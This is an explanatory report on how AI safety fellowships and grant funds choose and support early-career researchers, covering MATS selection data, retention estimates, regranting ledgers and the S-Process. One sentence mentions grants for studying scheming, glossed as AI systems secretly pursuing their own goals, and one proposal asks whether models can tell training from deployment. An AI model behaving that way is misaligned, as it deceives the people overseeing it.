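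Thomas-Walters argues that such figures may mostly reflect whom the programmes admit. The main evidence is that 30% of the alumni in the 2024 MATS survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated would probably have found another way into alignment.

That 30% said they would have attended MATS unpaid suggests that the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, wasn't what brought them there. They might still have needed the mentors and colleagues. In the survey, 82% of respondents chose their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% chose mentorship. A small grant for independent work provides neither. Working unpaid for a couple of months is also much easier than doing it for a year, so the 30% may overstate how many could have managed without funding for longer.

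Thomas-Walters also points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 fellows find alignment jobs, 50 of them would have done so without the programme, and employers had equally good candidates for 20 of the other 30 jobs. The programme's placement rate is 80%, but only 10 jobs went to someone better than the employer would otherwise have hired. This calculation may slightly understate the programme's effect, because the 20 candidates who lost out might have found other alignment jobs.

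This objection applies less to grants for independent research, because an independent researcher doesn't fill a job that someone else could have had. If the budget is fixed, though, the money could have gone to another applicant. And when the grant ends and the researcher applies for jobs, they may displace another candidate.

### Speed, screening and unpublished evaluations

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied to the audit that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It deliberately chooses the strongest applicants and does not expect all of them to owe their careers to it. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These answers are also self-reported, but they show why measuring retention after several years could miss what a programme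 achieves. A grant similarly helped Mukobi graduate earlier.

Another reply was that programmes screen people for employers. If a fellowship has picked the best few of many applicants and watched them do research for three months, a small organisation can hire with less effort and fewer mistakes. The programme would then be useful even if every fellow would have found a job anyway. Small grants also do some screening, since the Long-Term Future Fund accepted only 19% of applications in 2023–24. But an employer learns less from a fund's opinion of a proposal than from a mentor's reference. In the 2025 MATS survey, 21 respondents said a reference from their mentor had helped them.

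Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed evaluations of MATS but had not shared them publicly. Kidd thinks these might be better than independent evaluations, because judging the value of safety research takes technical knowledge that most professional evaluators lack. Kidd would welcome an independent evaluator with that knowledge but thinks it would be hard to staff. Other commenters objected that independent evaluation is normally more trustworthy, and that choosing which applicants to fund is different from finding out whether a programme changed anyone's career.

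Technical knowledge helps in judging a paper's quality, but it is much less useful for finding out whether someone still works in the field or what happened to the applicants a programme rejected. After a funding round for career programmes in many fields, Coefficient Giving remarked that applicants monitored their outcomes in widely different ways. Unless the foundation publishes its own evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether they include a comparison group.

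The audit found that AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thought the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little incentive to. If so, funders are partly responsible for the poor evidence, since they have paid for programmes without asking for anything better. In response to the audit, ML4Good, which runs training camps, published its own impact assessment, including a response rate and costs. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

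### How the alignment job market differs from academia

Alignment funders have so little evidence of their own that they might look to studies of academic grants. Those studies cover a very different job market, and some of the differences could make a grant matter more to who stays in alignment research, while others could make it matter less.

AI safety funding has grown so fast that people who narrowly miss a first grant may do almost as well as those who narrowly win one, even if a first grant would make a large difference in a field with a fixed budget. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Growth was uneven, and money was short in 2023, but someone who narrowly missed a grant that year probably had far more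 options by 2025.

Fast growth also makes it risky to apply old retention figures to new entrants. The alumni in the 2024 survey had finished MATS by the summer of 2023, when far fewer people were completing fellowships. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, compared with the 446 who went through MATS in its first four years. Żurek thinks the field needs senior mentors and experienced managers more than junior researchers. If so, a smaller share of new fellows will find jobs, even if they are well trained.

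The extra money doesn't automatically reach newcomers either. 80,000 Hours reports that a shortage of staff to assess grants limits how much several large funders can give. Small grants take a lot of staff time per dollar, so they could remain scarce even as total funding grows.

Applicants can also combine funders. One researcher asked the Long-Term Future Fund for a year's stipend, found most of the money elsewhere while the fund was still deciding, and received a $17,000 top-up. The project was about biosecurity, but the same could happen in alignment. A study of the fund's decisions would record this person as a grantee, although the fund paid for only a small part of the year. Counting such people as grantees makes the effect of funding look smaller than it is, as does the money that rejected applicants find elsewhere.

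Researchers can also leave grant funding for a company job, which usually pays more. The Long-Term Future Fund noted that the $71,000 stipend in Miles's later grant was substantially less than Miles could have earned elsewhere. A programmer who doesn't get an alignment grant can return to a software company within weeks, so a grant could matter more to whether someone stays in alignment research than to whether someone stays in academia. But it could also matter less, because some of those companies employ safety researchers too.

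The speed of a funding decision may matter as much as its result. 80,000 Hours notes that an applicant may be choosing between a grant and a full-time job, and that an answer one week sooner could change the choice. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and had other offers. Brewer thinks they would probably not have started their organisation if Coefficient Giving had been slower to offer seed funding. Studies that compare winners and losers of academic funding competitions can't detect this effect, because everyone in a round usually waits about as long for an answer.

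Most alignment grants are also far smaller than the awards in the academic studies. The 141 grants from 2023–24 averaged about $38,000, and most of the stipends covered 2 to 12 months. The smallest grant was $500 towards a student's laptop. Large awards such as the Veni or an R01 help partly by giving researchers years of protected time and a prestigious award on their CV, and a four-month stipend offers little of either. The American postdoctoral fellowships are closer in size, but their recipients worked in established labs and already had doctorates.

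### Does a safety job at an AI company count as staying?

People disagree about whether an alignment researcher's move to a company is a success or a loss, whereas there is little dispute in studies of academic careers about counting a move to industry as leaving.

MATS counts safety jobs at AI companies as alignment work. On this view, a researcher who takes one continues the same research with a salary and access to better models. Critics reply that these companies are creating the danger, and that safety work can help them sell their products.

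The same worry applies to research outside companies. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $40,000 to help turn work on steering language models into academic papers. Its managers saw that better steering could make the models more commercially valuable and speed up their development, but Zhang guessed the grant was still the right decision. A critic who objects to a company's safety team might object to some independent grantees for the same reason.

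The categories are hard to apply, even for people who agree on the principle. Some MATS alumni on company safety teams ticked both "AI alignment/control" and "AI capabilities" (making AI systems more powerful). MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person out of 72. Two of the people it removed had finished the programme too late to belong in the survey, and two others had answered after the data cutoff. Including the two late responses would raise the figure to three people out of 74, or 4.1%.

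Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. One commenter on the data asked which companies and roles these were, because a fellowship that sends people into capabilities work could do harm. Clay's low estimate suggests that this is uncommon, but it relies on job titles and the same quick judgement as the retention figure. It also leaves out everyone on a company safety team, the group the two sides disagree about.

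The definition of staying could change the estimated effect of a grant, as well as the retention rate. Suppose that two years after applying, 50 of 100 applicants who narrowly won a grant do independent or nonprofit research, 30 work on company safety teams and 20 have left the field. Among 100 applicants who narrowly missed one, the numbers are 35, 45 and 20. If company jobs count as staying, retention is 80% in both groups and the estimated effect is zero. If they don't, retention is 50% for the winners and 35% for the others, an estimated effect of 15 points. These figures are invented, but a real study would face the same choice, and nobody has published the number of former grantees on company safety teams.

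## How well can alignment funders predict who will do good work?

Grant funds and fellowships both choose applicants by guessing who will do good research. If those guesses are poor for applicants near the funding cutoff, chance decides which of them get a start in alignment. No alignment grant fund seems to have published a comparison of its scores with what its grantees went on to do. The fullest evidence is from a fellowship programme: MATS (2026), a collection of 31 analyses covering applicants to its sixth through tenth cohorts.

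The collection, dated 10 May 2026, seems to be unsigned and is separate from the main MATS website. But the data include applicants' test scores and mentors' ratings, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* also credits part of the work to someone called Sanyu, and MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, a staff profile, lists someone of that name as running the application process. Technical notes suggest that an AI coding tool did much of the analysis. Several of the written summaries contradict their own tables, so the tables are the better guide.

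### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS changed its selection process for the tenth cohort, which began in summer 2026. Until then, each "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) had mostly reviewed its own applicants. Under the new process, a language model first screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the rest. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one number:

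composite score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

An applicant who got a 3 for research skills, a 2 for technical execution and a 4 for soft skills would score 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.8 out of 4. Research experience counted for less if it was far from the mentors' topics. The top scorers then applied to particular streams, and the mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

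| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |
| Went on the waiting list | 63 | 3% |

The collection's overview lists about 600 people at the last stage, though that figure may cover only the empirical track. Everyone a stream ranked got an offer or a place on the waiting list. The 63 people on the waiting list are the clearest near misses, because at least one mentor had wanted to work with each of them.

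Rejection from MATS is weak evidence that someone could not do the work. When the programme accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. The acceptance rate has since fallen by more than half.

### Does the score predict whom mentors want?

The analyses measure prediction with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not rank, with a tie counting as half. A score that predicts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

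Suppose mentors rank two applicants, who scored 3.0 and 2.4, and leave out three others, who scored 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 (invented figures). Pairing each ranked applicant with each unranked one gives six pairs. The ranked applicant has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. But suppose the two lowest scorers were screened out for their scores before the mentors saw them. The three people the mentors considered form two pairs, and the ranked applicant has the higher score in one of them. The AUC is then 0.5, the same as expected by chance.

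The composite score's AUC fell for the same reason, though by less. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, it was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the last stage, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.72. The first figure is higher partly because people with low scores rarely reached the mentors. The second is a better guide to borderline decisions, and at that level the composite puts the wrong person ahead in about a third of pairs. The composite might do better if mentors reviewed everybody, because scores in the last stage are closer together.

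MATS also collected other information about applicants, but none of it clearly improved the prediction. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the most useful addition was a test of research taste, which raised the AUC by 0.05, though the interval just includes zero. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in added nothing.

The relationship between score and success in the last stage is also uneven. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 38% of the top tenth and 19% of the bottom tenth, but they ranked 30% of the third tenth from the bottom and only 2% of the fourth from the bottom. The written summary nevertheless describes a "strong composite floor" below which mentors almost never rank anyone, and recommends a cutoff at around the 30th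 to 40th percentile. By the table's figures, a cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked.

Many of the low scorers had reached the last stage by another route, for example because a language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream. They had strengths the composite didn't measure, so a typical low scorer would probably have done worse with the mentors. This is another case of collider bias, and it makes the composite look less useful than it is.

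One of MATS's special-advance routes was for applicants who had missed the composite bar but scored in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked 5 of the 14 people who advanced this way. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares these 14 with the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally, none of whom mentors ranked, and concludes that the route added clear value. But the strong coders had an average composite of 2.55, against 0.06 for the comparison group. A fairer comparison is with everyone in the last stage, of whom mentors ranked 19%. The strong coders' rate was 36%, but 14 people are too few to show that they did clearly better.

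Mentors also want different things. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, some streams' rankings followed the composite fairly closely, while others tended to favour people with lower scores. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is an account by an applicant who had no machine learning experience to list and scored 435 out of 600 on a coding assessment. Eight of nine streams and two other fellowships rejected the applicant, but the ninth stream, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. Accepted applicants are more likely to write such posts, but this one shows how much can depend on a single reader, and that applying to several places makes each reader matter less.

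### What mentors thought of the people they got

Mentors may choose applicants who don't go on to do good work. For the seventh to ninth cohorts, MATS can also compare applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. The tenth cohort had just started when the collection appeared, so nobody yet knows whether that cohort's composite score predicts performance.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looks at an automated coding test that all three cohorts took. People who did well were more likely to get in, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. But among those who got in, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The rank correlation for the three cohorts combined was about −0.09 (95% interval roughly −0.23 to +0.05), on a scale from −1 (the best coders get the worst ratings) to +1 (the two orders match).

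MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the rest of the application too, including education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. It reports R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

If guessing the average produces squared errors of 100 and the model produces 75, R² is 0.25, but the typical error falls by only 13%.

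| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and ratings (correlation) | Fellows in the R² model | R² | R² adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The written summary says that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts if we use the unadjusted figures. But those figures overstate how much applications explain, because any model fits the data it was built on a little, even if its inputs are random numbers. The models for the later cohorts appear to use nine inputs, and nine random inputs would produce an R² of about 0.17 for 55 fellows. The last column applies the standard correction, assuming five inputs for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. After that correction, it is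 fair to say that applications explain about a quarter of the variation at best.

Human reviewers may have done better than the language model. MATS ran a simplified version of the new automated grading on the eighth and ninth cohorts and compared the results with human reviewers' scores. The human scores had an R² of 0.16 and 0.18, and the automated scores had an R² of 0.05 and 0.06. The same correction reduces these to about 0.12 for the human scores and about 0.01 for the automated ones. The comparison is unfair to the tenth cohort's full composite, which uses richer grades, but MATS adopted that composite without evidence that it predicted performance.

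### How selection can hide a useful test

Mentors can rate only the people MATS admits, so the MATS analyses have the same problem as the NIH study that used only funded applications. This problem, called range restriction, makes any test look less useful than it is.

Suppose nine people apply to a programme. Each has a coding score and a research score of 1, 2 or 3, and no two people have the same pair of scores. The quality of each person's work is the sum of their two scores, and the programme admits everyone with a total of 4 or more.

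| Coding score (invented figures) | Average quality, all applicants | Average quality, admitted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

Among all applicants, the best coders do work 2 points better than the worst. Among those admitted, the difference is only 1 point, because a bad coder had to be an excellent researcher to get in. If everyone with a total of 5 or 6 took a job at an AI company instead, the three people left would all do work of quality 4, and coding ability would seem not to matter.

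A coding test may be good at screening out people who can't program but useless for choosing among those who can, so the MATS results do not show that coding tests are worthless. The collection recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS has changed the test since the ninth cohort but still lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants to the cohort starting in January 2027.

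Range restriction also weakens the one check that MATS did not design. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream that gives applicants a five-hour engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only +0.05 between the composite and scores on that test among the 87 people who completed it. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, and the interval runs from −0.17 to +0.26, so a modest relationship is still possible.

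### What counts as good work?

Mentors' ratings are themselves an imperfect measure. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. A mentor who gives a fellow a high score for research execution tends to give high scores in the other three areas too.

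If mentors' ratings are unreliable, that limits how well anything can predict them. Suppose two mentors' ratings of the same fellows had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure). Even perfect knowledge of the fellows' ability would then give an R² of only 0.6, so a model with an R² of 0.23 would explain more than a third of the predictable variation. Grant reviewers in science often agree less than that, but they judge a proposal, while a mentor sees months of someone's work. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations, which might make the ratings easier to compare.

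Other measures of good work barely agree with mentors' ratings. Each fellow writes a research plan, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings fell from +0.23 in the seventh cohort to +0.06 in the ninth. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published.

Publications look easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow published afterwards. These are probably too high, because each model was tested on the same fellows used to build it, and one cohort had only 21 of them. In the later cohorts, the most useful input was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record. This fits Sempere's finding that past work was associated with success among the Long-Term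 Future Fund's early grantees. Past work may be the best available guide, but relying on it favours people who could afford to start without a grant.

Changing the selection process has had no obvious effect on ratings. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, average ratings in the sixth to ninth cohorts were 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher was 40% in the ninth cohort, compared with 22% to 33% earlier. That might be a real improvement, or the mentors might have changed.

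In an online argument about MATS, a critic who hires for another organisation said that the typical fellow had become worse as the programme grew, and that many fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A MATS organiser replied that technical ability had risen and that more mentors now wanted people who were good at running experiments. Both could be right, because they are judging fellows by different standards. A selection method cannot predict good work until the funder decides which standard it cares about.

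### Do people improve after being turned down?

About a quarter of applicants to MATS's tenth cohort had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with first-time applicants.

| | Returning: share ranked by mentors | First-time: share ranked by mentors | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15.2% | 6.2% | 2.4 | 9 points |
| Empirical applicants in the last stage | 25.9% | 14.6% | 1.8 | 11 points |

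The written summary says the gap "narrows substantially" in the last stage and that mentors do not see the two groups very differently. The ratio shrinks, but the gap in percentage points grows. Mentors ranked returning applicants nearly twice as often as first-timers, although the two groups' average composite scores were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44). The mentors apparently saw something the composite did not measure. Returning applicants may have written better essays, picked more suitable streams, or already known some of the mentors.

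These figures could arise even if nobody improved after being rejected. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants are strong, with a 25% chance of being ranked in any round, and the other 80 are weaker, with a 1.5% chance. On average, mentors rank 6.2 of the 100. Then suppose that 100 rejected people have the same mix of chances, and that 18 of the strong ones and 13 of the weaker ones apply again. Mentors would rank about 4.7 of those 31, or 15%. The success rate more than doubles only because most of the weaker applicants didn't reapply.

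MATS asked applicants only whether they had applied before, not when or how far they got. Some returning applicants may have narrowly missed a place, and others may have failed the first screen. All of them had also had more time to study, which would probably have helped them even if they had never applied before. To separate these explanations, MATS would need to know how each returning applicant did last time and what happened to those who did not reapply.

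Reapplying can still make sense. MATS encourages it, does not count earlier applications against anyone, and reports that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

### A funding bar that moves

Whether the Long-Term Future Fund supports an applicant can depend on when they apply. The fund raised its funding bar in late 2022 and calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, assuming its managers had scored consistently.

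By 2023, applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month, and the fund put roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants above its new bar on hold until it could raise more money. If the new bar and the hold had both applied to the early 2022 grants, only about 43% would have gone ahead without delay, since 72% were above the bar and 60% of those would have avoided the hold. One applicant wrote that they had applied in April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails.

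The fund's managers did not claim great precision. One guessed that they explicitly estimated a grant's value for 5% to 20% of applications. Another said they usually compared an application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised cases of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One applicant, who had already published at major machine learning conferences, wanted $60,000 for six months of research on whether language models can tell training from deployment. An expert in international law wanted $25,000 to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks. A group in Southeast Asia wanted $50,000 to keep building a local AI safety community that had grown from 20 members to more than 250.

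The fund did not reveal which of these it had funded, and a reader asked for the decisions. They would be hard to guess, because the applicants all had relevant achievements and the projects were so different that a manager had to compare a law book with an experiment, as well as one person with another. Publishing the decisions would help outsiders see how the fund chose, but not whether it chose well. The managers said in 2023 that they were evaluating some past grants for people learning new skills and expected to publish the results, but these do not seem to have appeared.

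### What programmes tell the people they reject

A programme that cannot reliably rank borderline applicants can still influence what they do next. In 2026 an applicant who had been rejected several times used an AI model to help compare rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, mostly AI safety fellowships and courses. Many organisations sent every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they had come to being accepted. Almost all advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact's courses, which some recipients had presumably already taken.

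Some programmes do more for near misses. Lateral Workshop, an introductory programme, tells its top rejected applicants that they were strong candidates. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that puts near misses on a waiting list and another that invites overqualified people to apply as teachers. Horizon, which places people in US policy jobs, invites the best applicants it turned down for one programme to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington. MATS sends different letters at different stages. One person who reached its last stage received long comments on their work test, although a language model had written much of them.

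The applicant who collected the letters thinks better ones would keep more people in the field. That is plausible, since discouragement may be one reason so many applicants who narrowly missed a grant in Dutch science never applied again. But none of these programmes seems to have published how many people applied again after each kind of letter. Personal feedback also takes staff time, and in some countries it can create legal risk if it suggests that the organisation discriminated against the applicant.

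The comparison also proposes sorting rejected applicants into groups, such as near misses, people who need more training, and "long-shots" who might not be a good fit even with more training. The MATS data are a reason to use the last label carefully. Mentors ranked 11 of the 58 people who scored in the bottom tenth at the last stage, and a low score predicts even less about how someone will do after another year of study. Wrongly telling an applicant that they came close does little harm, but telling a capable one that they are a long shot could end a career that another programme would have helped to start.

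## Does it matter who decides on a small grant?

When reviewers disagree about an applicant, the decision depends on how the funder combines their opinions. Some funders average the scores. Others let a single person approve a grant, or give several evaluators each a share of the money to award. An applicant with one passionate supporter and one firm critic could get a grant under some of these arrangements but not others.

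### A committee that averages its scores

Until it closed in 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund relied on a standing committee of part-time managers. Suppose three of them scored an unusual theory proposal when the average needed for funding was 2.9. If two gave it a 4 and the third thought it was hopeless and gave it −1, the average would be 2.33 and the applicant would get nothing. One enthusiastic manager could also get a proposal funded, because scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3, even though the other two managers would each have rejected it on their own.

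Second scores were optional, however. If only the lead evaluator scored an application, that person in effect decided alone.

The managers also relied on people outside the committee, so applicants to a committee can benefit from contacts too. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), their write-up of that April's grants, they wrote that several people they trusted had recommended one applicant and that an academic they trusted had a good impression of another.

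The committee was fairly quick. Bergal and colleagues give a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023.

### One person with a budget

Manifund gives each regrantor a budget, and they can commit money from it to a project without persuading anyone else on the programme. Other regrantors can argue against the grant or decline to add money, but they can't cancel it. Regrantors can also look for projects themselves. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, explained a $200,000 grant to a research group called Forethought by writing "I asked Forethought to apply."

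Manifund's regranting programme is unusually easy to study because its ledger, *Where regrantors give*, lists every grant, often with the regrantor's reasons. The programme has made 331 grants worth $5.1 million since it began. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 regrantors made 146 grants worth about $1.98 million. The shares below are based on the ledger's rounded amounts.

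| Part of the 2025 cycle | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Largest project (Forethought, five grants) | $365,000 | 18% |
| Eight largest projects (32 grants) | $1,112,000 | 56% |
| The 72 grants of $5,000 or less | about $183,000 | 9% |
| Two grants labelled as career support | $70,000 | 3.5% |

The median grant was about $6,500, but the mean was about $13,600 because a few large grants took much of the money. The common description of regranting as a way to fund individuals fits the many tiny grants, which paid for things like conference travel and experiments, better than it fits where most of the dollars went. The eight largest projects included a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, a fellowship for bloggers, the company that runs LessWrong, and Forethought.

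The 3.5% figure understates support for individuals because it counts only grants whose titles mention career support. It leaves out, for example, $20,000 for someone to spend three months contributing to evaluation software and $21,000 for one person's experiments on models. Adding these brings the share to 5.6%, and other project grants probably paid some researchers' living costs. Even so, when Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000 to LessWrong's parent company, he remarked that the budget had really been meant for individuals studying scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals.

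One regrantor, Joel Becker, made both career support grants, of $38,000 and $32,000. Without Becker, the cycle might have had no career support grants. A regranting programme's support for newcomers can depend heavily on one person's taste, and applicants can't know whether next year's regrantors will share it.

Regrantors can also start small and add more as they learn about a project. Becker gave AI Digest, which makes demonstrations of what AI can do, $72,000 in four grants over six months. When Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus, a new research group in Sydney, one stated reason was that an earlier favourable view of one of its members had "stood up well". A committee could also pay in stages, but a person who already knows the grantee can decide on the next payment with less work.

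Neither Manifund nor its regrantors seem to have published how many of the people they funded are still in alignment. Some early grants appear to have led to larger projects, as in the case of Lyptus, but regrantors naturally write more about the people they want to keep funding.

### Several funders and one algorithm

The S-Process lets several people fund different things without having to agree. Its name is short for "simulation process", because participants can simulate where the money would go under different choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, developed it with Andrew Critch and others. Funders decide how much they trust each evaluator, evaluators decide how much they value each project, and software calculates which funders pay for which projects.

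The version at *Lightcone Commons* has the simplest rules. When two people want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one wants to give more than the other does, that person covers the rest.

Suppose Farah has $80,000 to give away and Gus has $40,000. Farah wants one evaluator, Ines, to direct $60,000 and another, Jon, to direct the rest. Gus trusts only Ines. Farah and Gus split Ines's first $60,000 two to one, so Farah pays $40,000 and Gus pays $20,000. Gus then gives Ines his other $20,000, and Farah gives Jon her other $40,000. Ines now has $80,000 to direct and Jon has $40,000.

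Both evaluators rank an interpretability study first. Ines thinks it should get $60,000, but Jon would stop at $30,000. They split the first $30,000 two to one, and Ines pays the other $30,000. She spends her remaining $30,000 on a training course. Jon spends $30,000 on a year of theory that Ines considers worthless.

| Project (invented figures) | Through Ines | Through Jon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
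| Interpretability study | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Training course | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Year of theory | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

Ines can't veto the theorist but can try to persuade Farah to trust Jon less. If Farah decided that Ines should direct $90,000, the same rules would leave Jon with $20,000 and the theorist with $15,000. A sceptic in an S-Process therefore has to persuade the funders, while a sceptic on an averaging committee only has to enter a low score.

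The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own version is more elaborate. Evaluators draw a curve for each applicant showing how much each extra dollar would be worth. An applicant's first $20,000 might be worth a great deal and the next $200,000 very little. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the algorithm takes turns among the evaluators and uses their curves to decide where the next money should go.

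### What the S-Process funds that an average would not

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations often depended on a single group of evaluators. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups: a main one, one focused on fairness and one focused on freedom. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations and breaks down 88 of them by group. In 33 of those 88 (38%), only one group recommended any money. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 came entirely from the freedom group, and MATS's $289,000 came entirely from the main group.

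The process also included an artificial evaluator that averaged everyone's curves. It gave something to only 3 of the 33 projects with a single group behind them, but to 28 of the other 55. This is roughly what you would expect if averaging hurts projects with a few strong supporters.

A group that gave a project nothing didn't necessarily dislike it. Once one group has paid for most of what a project needs, the others have less reason to add money. The artificial evaluator also had only $3.58 million to allocate, and the fairness group only $1.8 million. So some of the 33 projects may have had support from groups that gave them nothing.

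Most of these grants were not small. Only 29 of the 88 recommendations were under $150,000, and nearly all of those were for organisations. Three researchers listed under their own names got recommendations of $202,000 to $258,000 each.

### Lightcone Commons and the strain on evaluators

Lightcone Commons brought the S-Process to a wider group of funders in 2026 and planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund offered about $2 million each. Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November, according to the platform's *The commons without the tragedy*. It is far too early to know what became of the recipients.

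Anyone can apply on the platform by answering four questions, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied. Neither funders nor evaluators can block each other's grants, though the platform's staff may refuse to handle a particular payment. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, each funder can choose whether to make their grants public, and evaluators can publish their own rankings. Outsiders may therefore see less of who chose what than they can on Manifund's ledger.

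Several of these choices respond to problems at the Survival and Flourishing Fund that one of its 2026 evaluators described in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work and asked them to look through about 150 to 200 applications. This evaluator took much longer and read none of them in full. Some evaluators also struggled to express their opinions as curves. One had entered curves under which no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed them after the evaluator who wrote the post objected. A colleague, possibly the one who changed the curves, thought the original numbers had made more sense in context but agreed with the post's criticisms.

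The head of the organisation that runs the process replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the work. After four rounds as an evaluator, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more positive overall in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, but he also found the process under strain and had sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours. The strain matters for small grants because a $20,000 stipend and a $1 million organisation take up the same evaluators' time. Lightcone Commons tries to ease the problem by letting evaluators ignore subjects they don't know well, but an applicant in an unpopular subject might then have only one or two readers.

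### How fast can someone say yes?

| | Who can approve a grant | What one sceptic can do | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund committee | Managers whose average score clears the bar | Pull the average below the bar | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 |
| Manifund regrantor | One regrantor | Argue, or decline to add money | Up to the regrantor |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | An evaluator whom a funder trusts | Persuade the funder or other evaluators | About five months, once a year |
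| Lightcone Commons | A funder, or an evaluator whom a funder trusts | Persuade funders | About two months after the first deadline |

Both S-Process funders have had to add a way for one person to decide quickly. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, chosen individuals can make "speculation grants" before the main round ends, and they approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors" with their own budgets, much like Manifund's regrantors.

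The platform gives these grantors an incentive to predict what the slower process will support. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $30,000, $10,000 of that allocation goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $20,000. If the project gets nothing in that round, the grantor has $10,000 less to give. Funders can also top up the budgets of grantors whose grants turn out well. The people running the platform hope that eventually most successful applicants will get at least some money within two weeks.

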